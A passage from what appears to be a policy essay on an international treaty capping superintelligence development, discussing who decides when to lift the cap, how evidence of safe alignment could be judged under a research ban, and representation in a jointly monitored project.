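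The power to decide when the danger has passed is the hardest to limit. Before lifting a cap, Scher and colleagues would want a consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They add that leaders may also want solutions to problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. Each extra condition gives opponents of lifting the cap another reason to keep it, and a vague standard for unemployment might never be met. A public statement from late 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, would keep a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

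Scientists may find it hard to agree under a research ban, because the most convincing tests might require models that the ban forbids. Treaty members could choose in advance which experiments would count as evidence, who would judge them and what share of the judges would have to agree. They could then raise the cap in steps and test the new models after each step. The council would have to explain every year which conditions remained unmet. It makes sense to demand strong evidence before each increase, because raising the cap too early could be irreversible, whereas keeping it too long would do harm that members could still stop.

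A jointly monitored project would again raise the question of representation. If the council ran it, the United States and China would control both the first superintelligence and the halt that had kept others from building one. Other countries would have good reason to demand a say in the project before agreeing to the cap. Scher and colleagues also expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In that case, the halt could end in a race before members had met any of its conditions.
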